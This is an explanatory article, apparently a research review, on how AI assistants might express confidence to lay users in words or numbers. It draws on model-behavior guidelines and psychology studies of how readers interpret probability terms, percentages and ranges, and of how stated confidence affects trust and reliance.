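# Should AI assistants tell lay users how confident they are in numbers, and can those numbers be audited?

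## What does it mean for an assistant to state its confidence?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in fluent everyday prose, and some of what they write is false. A *confidence statement* is any wording or number an assistant uses to tell a user how likely its claim is to be true. For example, someone who has just applied for a new passport might ask whether it will arrive before a flight in four weeks. The assistant could reply "Yes, it will arrive in time," "It will probably arrive in time," or "There is about a 70% chance that it will arrive in time."

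The flat reply states no doubt. "Probably" is a *verbal probability*, a word or phrase for how likely something is. "About 70%" is a *numeric probability*, which can also be a fraction, a frequency ("7 in 10") or a range. The person asking is often a *lay user*, someone without training in statistics or the subject of the question, and has to decide whether to pay for the express service. It is an open question which reply serves them best, and how far anyone outside the company that built the assistant could check the number.

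### What the 70% is about

The confidence figure can reflect how often an outcome occurs. Perhaps 70% of applications submitted at this time of year come back within four weeks, and nothing in the question shows whether this one will, so even a better assistant with the same information would answer 70%.

A stated confidence can also describe the chance that the assistant has its facts right. Suppose the assistant is 70% confident that the passport office quotes three weeks for a standard renewal. The quoted time is a fixed fact that anyone could check on the office's website, and the 70% is the chance that the assistant has it right. For a plain forecast, such as "the passport will arrive in time", the chance that the claim is right is the same as the chance that the event happens. The two differ when the claim is itself a probability. An assistant can be 95% sure that a medicine causes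 drowsiness in 10% of patients, and a hurried reader could remember either number.

Estimates also differ in firmness, or how little new evidence should change them. The assistant might say "about 70%" based on ten thousand recent delivery records, or based on a vague sense that passports usually turn up. One traveler's story of a six-week wait should barely change the first estimate, but might reasonably lower the second to 50%. A single percentage can't show this difference, but a range can convey some of it, such as 65 to 75% for the first estimate and 40 to 90% for the second.

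In its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) sorted uncertainty by cause instead. It lists five causes: limits of knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, questions with no definitive answer, and predictions. Predictions fall under the chance of an event, and gaps in knowledge fall under the chance that a claim is correct. Unclear requests fit neither category well, since a percentage is little help to a user whose question the assistant has misunderstood. Questions with no definitive answer (OpenAI's examples include private information and historical counterfactuals) may never yield a *settled claim*, meaning a claim whose truth or falsity someone has established. Nobody can score the confidence stated with a claim until the claim is settled.

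### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. *Discrimination* is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how confident it is on average. An assistant can have either without the other. Suppose three assistants answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right.

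| Assistant | Confidence it states | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 70% on every answer | perfect | 50%, no better than chance |
| Birch | 99% on its 70 right answers, 90% on its 30 wrong ones | poor: averages 96%, right 70% of the time | 100% |
| Cedar | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on 40 answers (16 right) | perfect | 79% |

The discrimination column shows how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Ash's 70% is accurate as an average but useless for deciding which answers to double-check. Birch's numbers separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so a statistician who had seen all 100 results would learn to throw out every "90%". A lay user who saw only one of those answers would believe something false. Cedar is the best choice, though it separates right from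 wrong less sharply than Birch.

Birch's fault is also easier to fix. If the pattern holds on new questions, a developer can replace its 99% with a number near 100% and its 90% with a number near zero. No conversion can fix Ash's fault, because its numbers contain no information about which answers are wrong.

A single reply can't show either property. If the passport comes late, that doesn't prove the 70% wrong, because three in ten such forecasts should fail. Telling a well-calibrated assistant from a bluffing one requires a series of claims whose outcomes are known.

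### Where the number comes from

There are three ways to get a confidence number from a language model. The model can write the number in its answer, generating it like the rest of the text; researchers call this *verbalized confidence*. Someone with the right access can read it from the token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word. Or someone can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer, so 14 replies of "in time" out of 20 give 70%.

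These methods measure different things and need not agree. Token probabilities apply to specific wordings, so "Yes", "It should" and "You'll be fine" divide the probability among them even though they make much the same claim. Counting repeated answers measures consistency, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it 20 times out of 20. The written number is more generated text, and nothing forces it to match either of the other measures. *Faithfulness* is the match between the confidence a model states and the confidence researchers measure from its internal signals or repeated answers. It is separate from calibration, because a model that states 100% confidence in a false answer is still faithful if it gives that answer 20 times out of 20.

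In an ordinary chat window, users see only what the model writes. Experiments can test how well that text tracks the truth, but developers also influence whether it includes a confidence number at all.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs the assistant to express doubt in conversational language by default and to "avoid quantifying its uncertainty", for example with percentages or confidence intervals, unless the user or the developer who built the application explicitly asks for numbers. So the assistant should answer the passport question with "probably", and say "about 70%" only if the traveler or the developer has asked for a figure.

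OpenAI supplied stock phrases for expressing uncertainty. "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" are for when the assistant has no leading guess. "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" are for when it has a guess with a decent chance of being wrong. Others are for flagging a specific weak point, such as "If my information is up to date". Many people would take "It might be" as much weaker than "I believe", though OpenAI listed them for the same situation.

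The default applies to numbers that express confidence, not to numbers that describe the world. When asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, the assistant may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but OpenAI marked a bare "127" as a violation. An approximate range is therefore acceptable if it describes the quantity and has no percentage attached.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that an assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does. The need grows with the degree of doubt and the harm a wrong answer could cause. Hedging can also make an answer worse. One of OpenAI's worked examples concerns an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a standard formula computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" is widely available online, and an assistant that recalls it correctly but adds "If I remember correctly" is marked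 as having minor issues. For the less common "gremlin", the approved reply is to admit doubt and recommend a dedicated tool. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe" is a violation, and OpenAI called giving the same wrong hash without the qualifier worse.

These verdicts are based on a ranking of outcomes. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Researchers call declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", *abstention*. OpenAI added that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty.

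That addition is needed because the ranking orders the outcomes without setting how much better one is than the next, and the assistant's best choice depends on those differences. Suppose a flat answer scores 1 point if right and −2 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 0.8 if right and −0.8 if wrong, and abstaining scores 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering flatly earns p − 2(1 − p) on average, and hedging earns 0.8p − 0.8(1 − p). The assistant does best to answer flatly when p is above 6/7, or about 86%, to hedge between 50% and 86%, and to abstain below 50%. If a wrong flat answer scores −0.9 instead of −2, the order of the five outcomes stays the same, but hedging is never the best choice, and the assistant should answer flatly whenever p exceeds about 47%. Both a cautious assistant and a brazen one can therefore conform to the ranking. OpenAI's remarks about stakes suggest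 the harsher penalty but don't specify its size.

The ranking is coarse in another way, since "hedged" covers everything between certainty and silence. An assistant that writes "I think" satisfies the ranking equally well whether it is 55% or 95% confident.

The section on uncertainty was a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, which context alone could override. The duty to be forthright about knowledge and confidence was one level higher, where only an explicit instruction could override it. OpenAI thus treated honesty about doubt as a firmer requirement than the format for expressing it.

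OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since then. Its *Model Release Notes* record a revision in December 2025, mainly about teenage users, and another on 18 August 2026. The August revision added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that predate step-by-step reasoning. The list of changes does not name the rule on percentages, though it does mention a few other small changes.

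OpenAI's revision of 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganized the document around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also adjusts some behavioral defaults and removes most of the detailed style guidance, leaving style to adapt to what people prefer. The October 2025 default against percentages could be among the adjusted defaults or the removed style guidance, so it is unclear whether it still applies. There is some reason to think it does, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with guidelines still serving as weak defaults.

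None of these versions describes how the models behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how closely models follow it. Seven months later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic says less about form. In January 2026 it published a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. The company asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence but prescribes no format, so Claude could meet that standard with "probably", with "70%", or with a sentence on why it is unsure. This fits a broader difference between the companies. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an appeal to character and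 virtue.

### Words or numbers

Stating confidence as a number lets users calculate whether a precaution is worth its price. If express passport service costs $60 and missing the flight would cost $500, a 30% chance of a late passport means an expected loss of $150, so paying for express is sensible (assuming it would remove the risk). Users can't do that calculation with "probably". Numbers can also be checked. If an assistant gives 70% confidence to a thousand claims that are later settled, anyone can count how many were true. To check claims marked "probably", someone must first decide what share of them should be true, and a developer who decides that afterwards can make almost any record look respectable.

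However, a lay user may misread the figure, or mistake the chance that a claim is correct for the chance that an event will happen. A percentage can also suggest a measurement that never took place, and "73%" does this more than "about 70%". If the model has little basis for its number, a vague word may be more honest. Words also fit the flow of a conversation, and unlike a percentage, they can identify what the traveler should check, as in "if my information is up to date".

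But edits for style can also change how a model words its confidence. OpenAI listed fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" among the improvements in its GPT-5.3 Instant model of March 2026, saying that both can interrupt a conversation. The changes may well have made the answers better, but an outsider who has only the wording to go on would struggle to tell whether a model that hedges less has become more reliable or only smoother.

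Giving numbers on request, as the 2025 rule did, is a reasonable compromise for people who know to ask, but lay users may be the least likely to ask. How much they miss without the numbers depends on how they interpret "probably" and "70%".

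## How do lay readers interpret "likely" and "70%"?

Psychologists have been asking people what "likely" means since the 1960s. The quickest way is to show someone a sentence containing the word and ask for a *best estimate* of the probability the writer had in mind. Many researchers also ask for the lowest and highest probabilities the writer could have meant. The difference between those two is the reader's *spread*. For example, a reader who puts "likely" at about 70% but thinks it could mean anything from 55% to 85% has a spread of 30 percentage points.

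A slower method treats the word's meaning as a matter of degree. Participants rate how well the word fits each of a series of probabilities from 0% to 100%. Someone might rate "likely" as a poor fit for 45%, a fair fit for 60%, a perfect fit for 75% and a poor fit for 95%. Psychologists call the resulting curve a *membership function*. It peaks at the probability the person thinks the word fits best, and its slopes show how sharply the fit declines on either side.

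Even a single person can take a verbal probability to mean a wide range of numbers. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) reviews recent research from medicine, law, climate science and intelligence analysis. For some physicians, "possible" covers 63 percentage points, and the legal phrase "reasonable doubt" has an average spread of about 40 points. People also differ from one another, even on what numbers "certain" and "impossible" mean. In health alone, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found 33 studies of lay readers, covering 145 verbal probabilities.

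The average person uses no more than ten terms like "likely" to express probability, and different people use different ones. Ten terms can't distinguish many levels of probability, and they work worst at the low end, where readers take terms meant for chances below 10% to mean much higher chances. People also don't notice when they misunderstand each other. Dhami and Mandel cite evidence that how well people think they have communicated is unrelated to how well they actually have.

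### The climate panel's dictionary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has guidelines that reserve "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, "likely" for those above 66%, "unlikely" for those below 33% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers interpret the words that way.

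The researchers recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and used a slider to mark the probability the authors intended, along with its lowest and highest possible values. One group got no guidance, and another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numeric range beside each probability phrase, either the panel's own range or a narrower one.

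| Term | What the panel means | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, range printed beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without printed numbers, the typical reader put both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" at 33%. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Most errors were toward the middle of the scale, so readers took strong statements to be weaker than the panel intended. Printing the ranges in the sentence cut the share of best estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who ranked at least one pair of terms in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. Access to the table alone helped much less.

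The wording of the sentences may have caused some of this. To get enough examples of the low terms, the researchers rewrote four sentences, and three of the rewritten ones contain a double negative. One calls it "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Readers who misread the double negative and answer for the opposite event will pull the average toward the middle, mainly for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", where the medians were furthest off.

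Budescu's group also found this pattern beyond Illinois students. In its nationally representative survey in the United States, the average reading of "unlikely" was 44% and of "likely" 54%, according to Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*. The group then repeated the experiment with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Each participant read eight sentences, with either a link to the panel's table or the numbers in brackets. Wintle and colleagues report that 27% of readings agreed with the panel's definitions when readers had the link, and 40% when they had the brackets. Readers clicked the link only one time in eight. The pull toward 50% and the gain from printed numbers appeared across the samples, and the numbers also brought readings in different languages closer together.

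An agreement rate of 40% measures how often readers' interpretations match the panel's definitions, so it reveals little about how often people misunderstand "likely" in ordinary conversation. Someone who thinks "likely" means 60% has departed from the panel's definition but hasn't misused English. The definitions are also odd because they overlap, so anything above 90% is both "likely" and "very likely". The variation between readers is a more general finding. An AI assistant that writes "likely" has no table defining the word, and two users who read the same answer can interpret it as 55% and 85%.

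### Printing numbers beside the words

Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with seven terms whose ranges don't overlap, taken from the United States intelligence agencies. In this set, "likely" means 55–80% and "unlikely" means 20–45%. The 924 participants were members of the public, more than half of them in Australia. They read eight sentences from published intelligence reports. A control group saw the terms without their ranges. The others got the ranges through a link to the full table, in a box that appeared when they hovered over the term, or in brackets after the term.

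Wintle and colleagues compared each reader's range with the official one by dividing the width the two ranges share by the total width they cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. Under this method, readers lose points for giving a narrower range than the official one, even if theirs falls entirely inside it. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75%, when the official range is 55–80%, scores only 60%.

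For that reason, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalyzed the same data, measuring what share of the reader's own range lies inside the official one. The reader who answered 60–75% now scores 100%. But their measure is lenient, since someone who thinks "likely" means exactly 56% and someone who thinks it means exactly 79% would both score 100%. They also dropped 190 responses in which the lowest value exceeded the highest, whereas Wintle and colleagues had put the values in order.

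| What readers saw | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range, Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Hover box | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The choice of measure changes the level considerably but barely affects the ranking. Fewer than half of the people given the link or the hover box ever used it, even though the instructions pointed out the hover box. Those who did still did worse than people who were shown the brackets. This is evidence against defining a chat assistant's "likely" on a help page and relying on users to look it up.

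The bias toward 50% was weaker in this experiment. It appeared for the most extreme terms, but readers put "unlikely" at 29% and "likely" at 73% on average, slightly further from 50% than the midpoints of the official ranges. The size of the effect evidently depends on the sentences and on the ranges the authority has set.

Part of the gain from brackets comes from readers being able to copy "55–80%" from the sentence onto the slider. To some extent this is an advantage of numbers, since nobody can copy a number from "likely". But it means the experiments are stronger evidence that readers can pick up the figure than that they understand what it implies. Even with the range on the screen, 18% of best estimates fell outside it.

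If a numeric range conveys the probability on its own, the word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested this in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. Participants first saw NATO's dictionary for intelligence reports, which defines "likely" as 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%. They then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or, in another version, die). Some read only the word "likely" or "unlikely", others read the word with its range, and others read only the range.

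People who read only the word gave "likely" and "unlikely" almost the same median, close to 50%, even though they had just seen the definitions. Those who saw a range told the two apart well, and the range alone worked as well as the word and range together. Much of the difference came from people who answered 50%, which was six to nine times as common with words alone as with ranges alone. About 11% of the words-only group answered 50% and gave no spread around it, against 0.3% in each of the other groups. These people were no less numerate than the rest, but Mandel and Irwin suspect that they could not turn the word into a number. Without everyone who answered 50%, the medians returned to the official ranges, though readings of the words stayed closer to the middle than readings of the numbers.

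The collapse to 50% is suspiciously complete, and the forecast's wording may explain it. The forecast was that *half* of the civilians would survive, and participants in the words-only group who were looking for a number had only that one to use. The other groups also saw a percentage range. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how badly people read "likely" elsewhere, although its ranking of the formats agrees with the other studies.

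Researchers disagree about whether to keep words such as "likely". Budescu and colleagues recommend using both words and numbers, with the range made narrower or wider to match the evidence. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024), a review for doctors, also advises giving the numeric range with the term. Mandel and Irwin would drop the words. They worry that readers will naturally take the range in "likely (55–80%)" as the analyst's estimate for this particular event, when it only defines "likely". An analyst whose own estimate is 75–85% can't easily express it in that format, because it overlaps both "likely" and "very likely".

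An assistant could avoid the confusion because it doesn't have to use ranges from an official dictionary. If it writes "probably, about 65 to 75%", the range can be its estimate for the claim at hand, which is how the reader will take it anyway. But the word can still distort how readers interpret the number. Dhami and Mandel cite a study in which patients who read a word such as "common" with a "1 in X" figure gave higher estimates of a cancer drug's side effects than patients who read the figure alone.

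Another option is to base the dictionary's ranges on a survey of readers instead of a committee's choices, drawing each boundary where people are equally likely to use either of two neighboring words. Wintle and colleagues did this for the seven intelligence terms with answers from 809 people. A developer could do the same for the phrases an assistant uses most. These dictionaries do improve agreement when researchers test them on new readers, but an average range can't remove the differences between individual readers, and Dhami and Mandel judge that agreement is still far from complete.

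### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Verbal probabilities that stand for the same number can lead to different decisions. "There is a small probability that the passport will be late" makes the reader think about a late passport, while "It is unlikely that the passport will be late" makes the reader think about one that comes on time. Psychologists call this property *directionality*. Positive terms, such as "a small probability" and "some possibility", direct attention to the event happening, and negative terms, such as "unlikely" and "doubtful", direct it to the event not happening.

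One test for directionality is to see which reasons fit a sentence. "It is unlikely that Anna will pass, because she did not attend her classes" sounds natural, but it doesn't if the reason is "because she studied hard". The two reasons differ less in how natural they sound when "a small likelihood" replaces "unlikely", although readers give the two expressions similar percentages.

Wording can have a large effect on choices. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when its chance of working was called "some possibility" as when its effectiveness was called "quite uncertain", but a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probabilities.

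A role-playing experiment with 55 participants from a university shows the harm such an effect can do. The participants read landslide forecasts and decided 48 times whether to evacuate. They gained 20 points for evacuating before a landslide and lost 5 for evacuating needlessly. If they stayed, they lost 50 points if there was a landslide and gained nothing if there wasn't. If p is the chance of a landslide, evacuating is worth 20p − 5(1 − p) points on average and staying is worth −50p, so evacuating is better when p is above about 7%.

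With forecasts worded negatively, participants failed to evacuate before a landslide in 11% of decisions and evacuated needlessly in 17%. With forecasts worded positively, the figures were 6% and 31%. Positive wording therefore led to more wrong decisions overall, 37% against 28%, but participants still earned more points with it because the game penalized a missed landslide ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Under different penalties, they would have earned more points with the negative wording. Neither wording is neutral, so a writer who chooses between them is implicitly giving advice. Dhami and Mandel treat results like these as evidence that verbal probabilities bias decisions.

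People also vary more in how they interpret negative terms. In the intelligence experiment, best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation (how far answers typically lie from the average) of 21 points, against 13 for "likely". *Quantifying the qualities of language* (Hancock and Volante, 2020) similarly found that people differ more over what expressions of disagreement mean in questionnaires than over what expressions of agreement mean.

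Numbers reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. A percentage is attached to a named event, so readers tend to take "a 20% chance of delay" as pointing toward the delay, much as they would a positive term. Whoever writes the answer also still chooses between "a 20% chance of delay" and "an 80% chance that it comes on time". But a user who gets a percentage can subtract it from 100 to find the chance of the opposite outcome.

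### What the reader brings to the word

Readers also interpret a verbal probability differently depending on the event it describes. People take "rain is likely" to mean a higher chance in a wet month than in a dry one, because they combine the word with what they already expect. In eye-tracking studies, people look longer at the surrounding information when the probability is a word than when it is a number, which fits this account. In the climate experiment, participants gave "likely" higher values in a sentence about extreme hot and cold nights than in one about a 4-meter rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suggest that people read the word differently when the event is vague than when it is precise, but the two events also differ in other ways.

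The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret probability words, partly because speakers soften bad news. If a friend's shares have a 50% chance of losing value, people who want to spare the friend's feelings are more likely to call this "a small probability", while people who only want to inform are more likely to say "evenly probable". Listeners can therefore judge severe events less probable than mild ones, which then affects decisions such as whether to sell. An assistant that softens bad news could mislead its users in the same way.

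Context doesn't always affect how people interpret probability terms. Dhami and Mandel report that analysts distinguish less sharply between high- and low-probability terms when a forecast concerns failure than when it concerns success. Mandel and Irwin expected a similar effect when they switched the outcome between civilians surviving and civilians dying, but found none.

In medicine, context can override a word's intended meaning. Drug leaflets in the European Union describe side effects with words such as "common" and "rare", which regulators have defined as numeric ranges. "Common" means that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients have the side effect. In a study of 120 patients taking statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), those who read "common" put the chance at 34% on average, and those who read the equivalent number put it at 8%. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%. The review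 *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reports such overestimates across four experiments with more than 750 people. An assistant that accurately repeats a leaflet's "common" to a worried patient may therefore cause the same misunderstanding.

### How people misread numbers

Writers often prefer words because they fear that many readers can't handle numbers. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review about communicating the risk of broken bones, reports that many patients and physicians do misinterpret percentages. People may ignore the denominator, or feel that 10 out of 100 is different from 1 out of 10. Patients often see their own fracture risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate, although doctors consider it high.

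The patients in the last example may have understood what 20% meant, but they didn't know that it is high for a fracture. Adding a word such as "high" could have made that clear. Similarly, a user who reads "I'm 80% confident" may not know whether 80% is good for that kind of question.

However, people who are bad with numbers also tend to have more trouble with probability words. In the intelligence experiment, more numerate participants interpreted the words more in line with their official definitions (a correlation of 0.25 across the groups that had access to the definitions). Dhami and Mandel found in other studies that more numerate people distinguish verbal probabilities more finely, and that a change of subject affects their interpretations less. Precise percentages did not harm the performance of people with very low numeracy scores. The evidence is incomplete, and one of the studies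 used a fairly numerate sample. Still, these findings give little support to the usual reason for hiding the number from less numerate readers.

Readers can also understand a percentage as a number but misunderstand what it is a percentage of. A forecast of a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means that it rains on three out of ten days with conditions like those expected tomorrow. In a 2005 study, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means, and a majority chose this meaning only in New York. In the European cities, more people thought that it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. They had the wrong *reference class*, the set of cases that the percentage is a share of.

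Users can misread an assistant's "70%" at least as easily. It could mean that 70% of similar passport applications come back in time, or that 70% of the claims the assistant makes with that confidence are true. A user might even think that 70% of the answer's sentences are correct. "Of every 10 applications like yours, about 7 come back within four weeks" takes longer to read, but it makes clear which group the number describes. Such a sentence is harder to write naturally when the assistant is unsure of a fact, because the group is then the assistant's own past answers, which a lay user has no reason to think of.

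People use 50% both for a coin toss and to mean "I have no idea". The second use is common enough in surveys that researchers have named it the fifty-fifty blip. The two meanings coincide for a yes-or-no question about which the speaker knows nothing, but they differ when there are many possible answers. An assistant that gives a 50% chance that a treaty dates from 1648 has greatly narrowed down several centuries of possible dates, but a user who takes 50% to mean "I don't know" will miss that information.

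Readers disagree about which values in a range are most probable. Dhami and Mandel report that some people think the middle values are, others think all values are equally probable, and a few think the ends are more probable than the middle, even when the writer has said that the midpoint is the best estimate. Some readers take one end as the true answer and act on that alone. People recognize that a wider range means less certainty, but "60 to 80%" doesn't show how sure the speaker is that the right figure falls within it. In one study, nearly half of the participants who saw a range waited for more information before deciding, although they had a best estimate and waiting cost them money.

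Participants who averaged or multiplied probabilities did about equally poorly with ranges and with words, and better with single numbers. When two sources both call an event "likely", people tend to judge it more likely than either source alone suggests. When the sources give percentages, people are more inclined to average them. Raising the estimate makes sense if the sources have independent evidence, but it misleads someone who asks the same question of two assistants trained on much the same text.

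Researchers have not settled which numeric format works best. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* recommends statements like "7 in 100" over percentages. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, which is part of Making Numbers Meaningful, a large review of how to present health figures to patients and the public. Their article covers 218 findings from 99 articles on whether people can find, remember, compare, classify or calculate with a single probability.

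They rated most of the evidence as weak or insufficient. Of two comparably credible findings, one favored percentages and the other favored "so many per hundred or thousand". One of the more credible results was that people remember whole percentages best and do worse with each added decimal place, so an assistant has little reason to write "72.4%". A companion article, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), found that using a "1 in X" format changes how large a probability seems, as does describing gains rather than losses.

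Health researchers have compared one chart with another far more often than they have compared numbers with words. Of the project's 218 findings, 57 compared charts and only six compared numbers with words. The claim that numbers work better than words for lay readers therefore depends heavily on studies of climate and intelligence reports and on the leaflet experiments.

### Precise numbers for serious matters

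Dhami and Mandel conclude that writers should use precise numbers when they want to convey probability clearly about something important. They think words are adequate, and perhaps ideal, in most everyday situations, and they accept a numeric range where a single figure would misrepresent what is known. They also note that readers prefer numbers when the stakes are high.

Most of the evidence above supports them on one narrow point, that a speaker who means 70% gets that across to more people by saying "70%" than by saying "likely". The support is a little less broad than it looks, since Mandel is an author of the review, the NATO experiment and the re-analysis. But Budescu's and Wintle's groups, who prefer to keep the words, found the same advantage for printed numbers.

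The conclusion is harder to apply to chat assistants, because participants in nearly all of these experiments read isolated sentences from a report and could not reply. Dhami and Mandel say there is little research on conversation. A chat user can ask "how sure are you?" after reading "probably", or "70% of what?" after reading "70%", which might clear up a misreading that would have counted as an error in a slider task. A long chat might also make things worse, if something the assistant first called "possible" is later taken for granted.

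The studies also mostly concern whether something will happen or has happened in the world, such as a heat wave, a side effect or an attack, whereas assistants often need to express doubt about their own grasp of a fact. They do this with phrases like "I think" or "I believe", which the experiments with "likely" and "unlikely" did not test. Dhami and Mandel acknowledge the distinction between "I am 70% certain" and "there is a 70% chance", but deliberately set it aside in their review. Speakers favor words for gaps in their knowledge and numbers for outcomes that vary, so listeners may also treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. The review lists the growing use of AI as a source of probability estimates among its open questions.

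Another limitation is that the sliders recorded only what readers thought *the author* meant. A reader can understand exactly what an assistant means by 70% and still believe the claim almost completely because the answer is fluent and detailed, or hardly at all because the last answer was wrong. *Perceived confidence* is the likelihood that a reader personally assigns to a claim after reading the answer, and even a perfectly understood number may do little to change it.

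## What does stated confidence do to trust and reliance?

*Trust* is an attitude toward a source, and *reliance* is acting on what the source says. A traveler might trust an assistant but still phone the passport office, or think little of the assistant but follow its answer because the office is closed. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate the source, and reliance by checking whether they adopt its answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat logs record what users type next but mostly not what they believe or decide. The evidence on trust and reliance therefore comes mainly from experiments.

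The usual goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following right answers and rejecting wrong ones. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) traces this goal to the researchers Lee and See. Accepting a wrong answer is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*. By this standard, a confidence statement may do harm whether it raises or lowers trust.

An assistant's stated confidence can help users choose which answers to research themselves. Cedar gave 90% confidence to 60 answers (54 of them right) and 40% to another 40 (16 right), so a user who follows all 100 gets 70 right. If the user instead follows only the 90% answers and researches the other 40 questions, getting 60% of those right, the total is 54 + 24 = 78. Ash gives 70% to every answer, so its users would not know which ones to research. The gain also depends on the user being right more often than Cedar on the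 doubtful questions. Someone who would get only 40% of them right ends up with 70 either way.

### The preference paradox

People tend to express probabilities in words but prefer to receive them as numbers. Psychologists call this the *preference paradox*. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) cites five studies for it, published between 1980 and 1997. One plausible reason is that speakers know what they mean by "likely", so the word seems precise enough to them.

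A small study found a similar preference among chatbot users. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of answers with different confidence displays. Most preferred percentages to "high" or "low" because percentages seemed more exact, and one wanted them especially for health questions. A few objected that a percentage is also vague if nobody explains how the system calculated it.

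They also disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during an interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but the "already checked" reading is worrying because it gives users a reason to skip their own checks.

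In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, also by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice, and 59% said the same about everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. Giving numbers only on request would therefore leave out many people who say they want to know.

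### Credibility after a miss

In early experiments, from 2017 and 2018, Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that when an event happened after a forecaster had given it a low probability, people thought better of a forecaster who had said "20%" or "10%–30%" than of one who had said "unlikely". This fits the idea that listeners simply prefer numbers, in which case a forecaster who uses them should seem more credible whatever happens. But the less probable outcome always occurred in these experiments, so they could not show how people judge forecasters when the more probable outcome occurs.

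Collins and Mandel asked 258 adults in Canada and the United States to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser gave the chance of a substantial rise in words ("unlikely" or "likely") or in numbers ("about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance"). Participants imagined acting on the forecast, learned whether the stock had risen or fallen, and then rated the adviser's accuracy, their trust in the adviser, and how much credit or blame the adviser deserved.

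When the adviser had given a low probability and the stock rose anyway, the adviser was more credible after saying "20%" than after saying "unlikely" (*d* = 0.96). Most of the studies below also use *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When the stock fell, as the adviser had suggested it would, the adviser was more credible after saying "unlikely" (*d* = 0.80). Saying "likely" rather than "70%" made no detectable difference.

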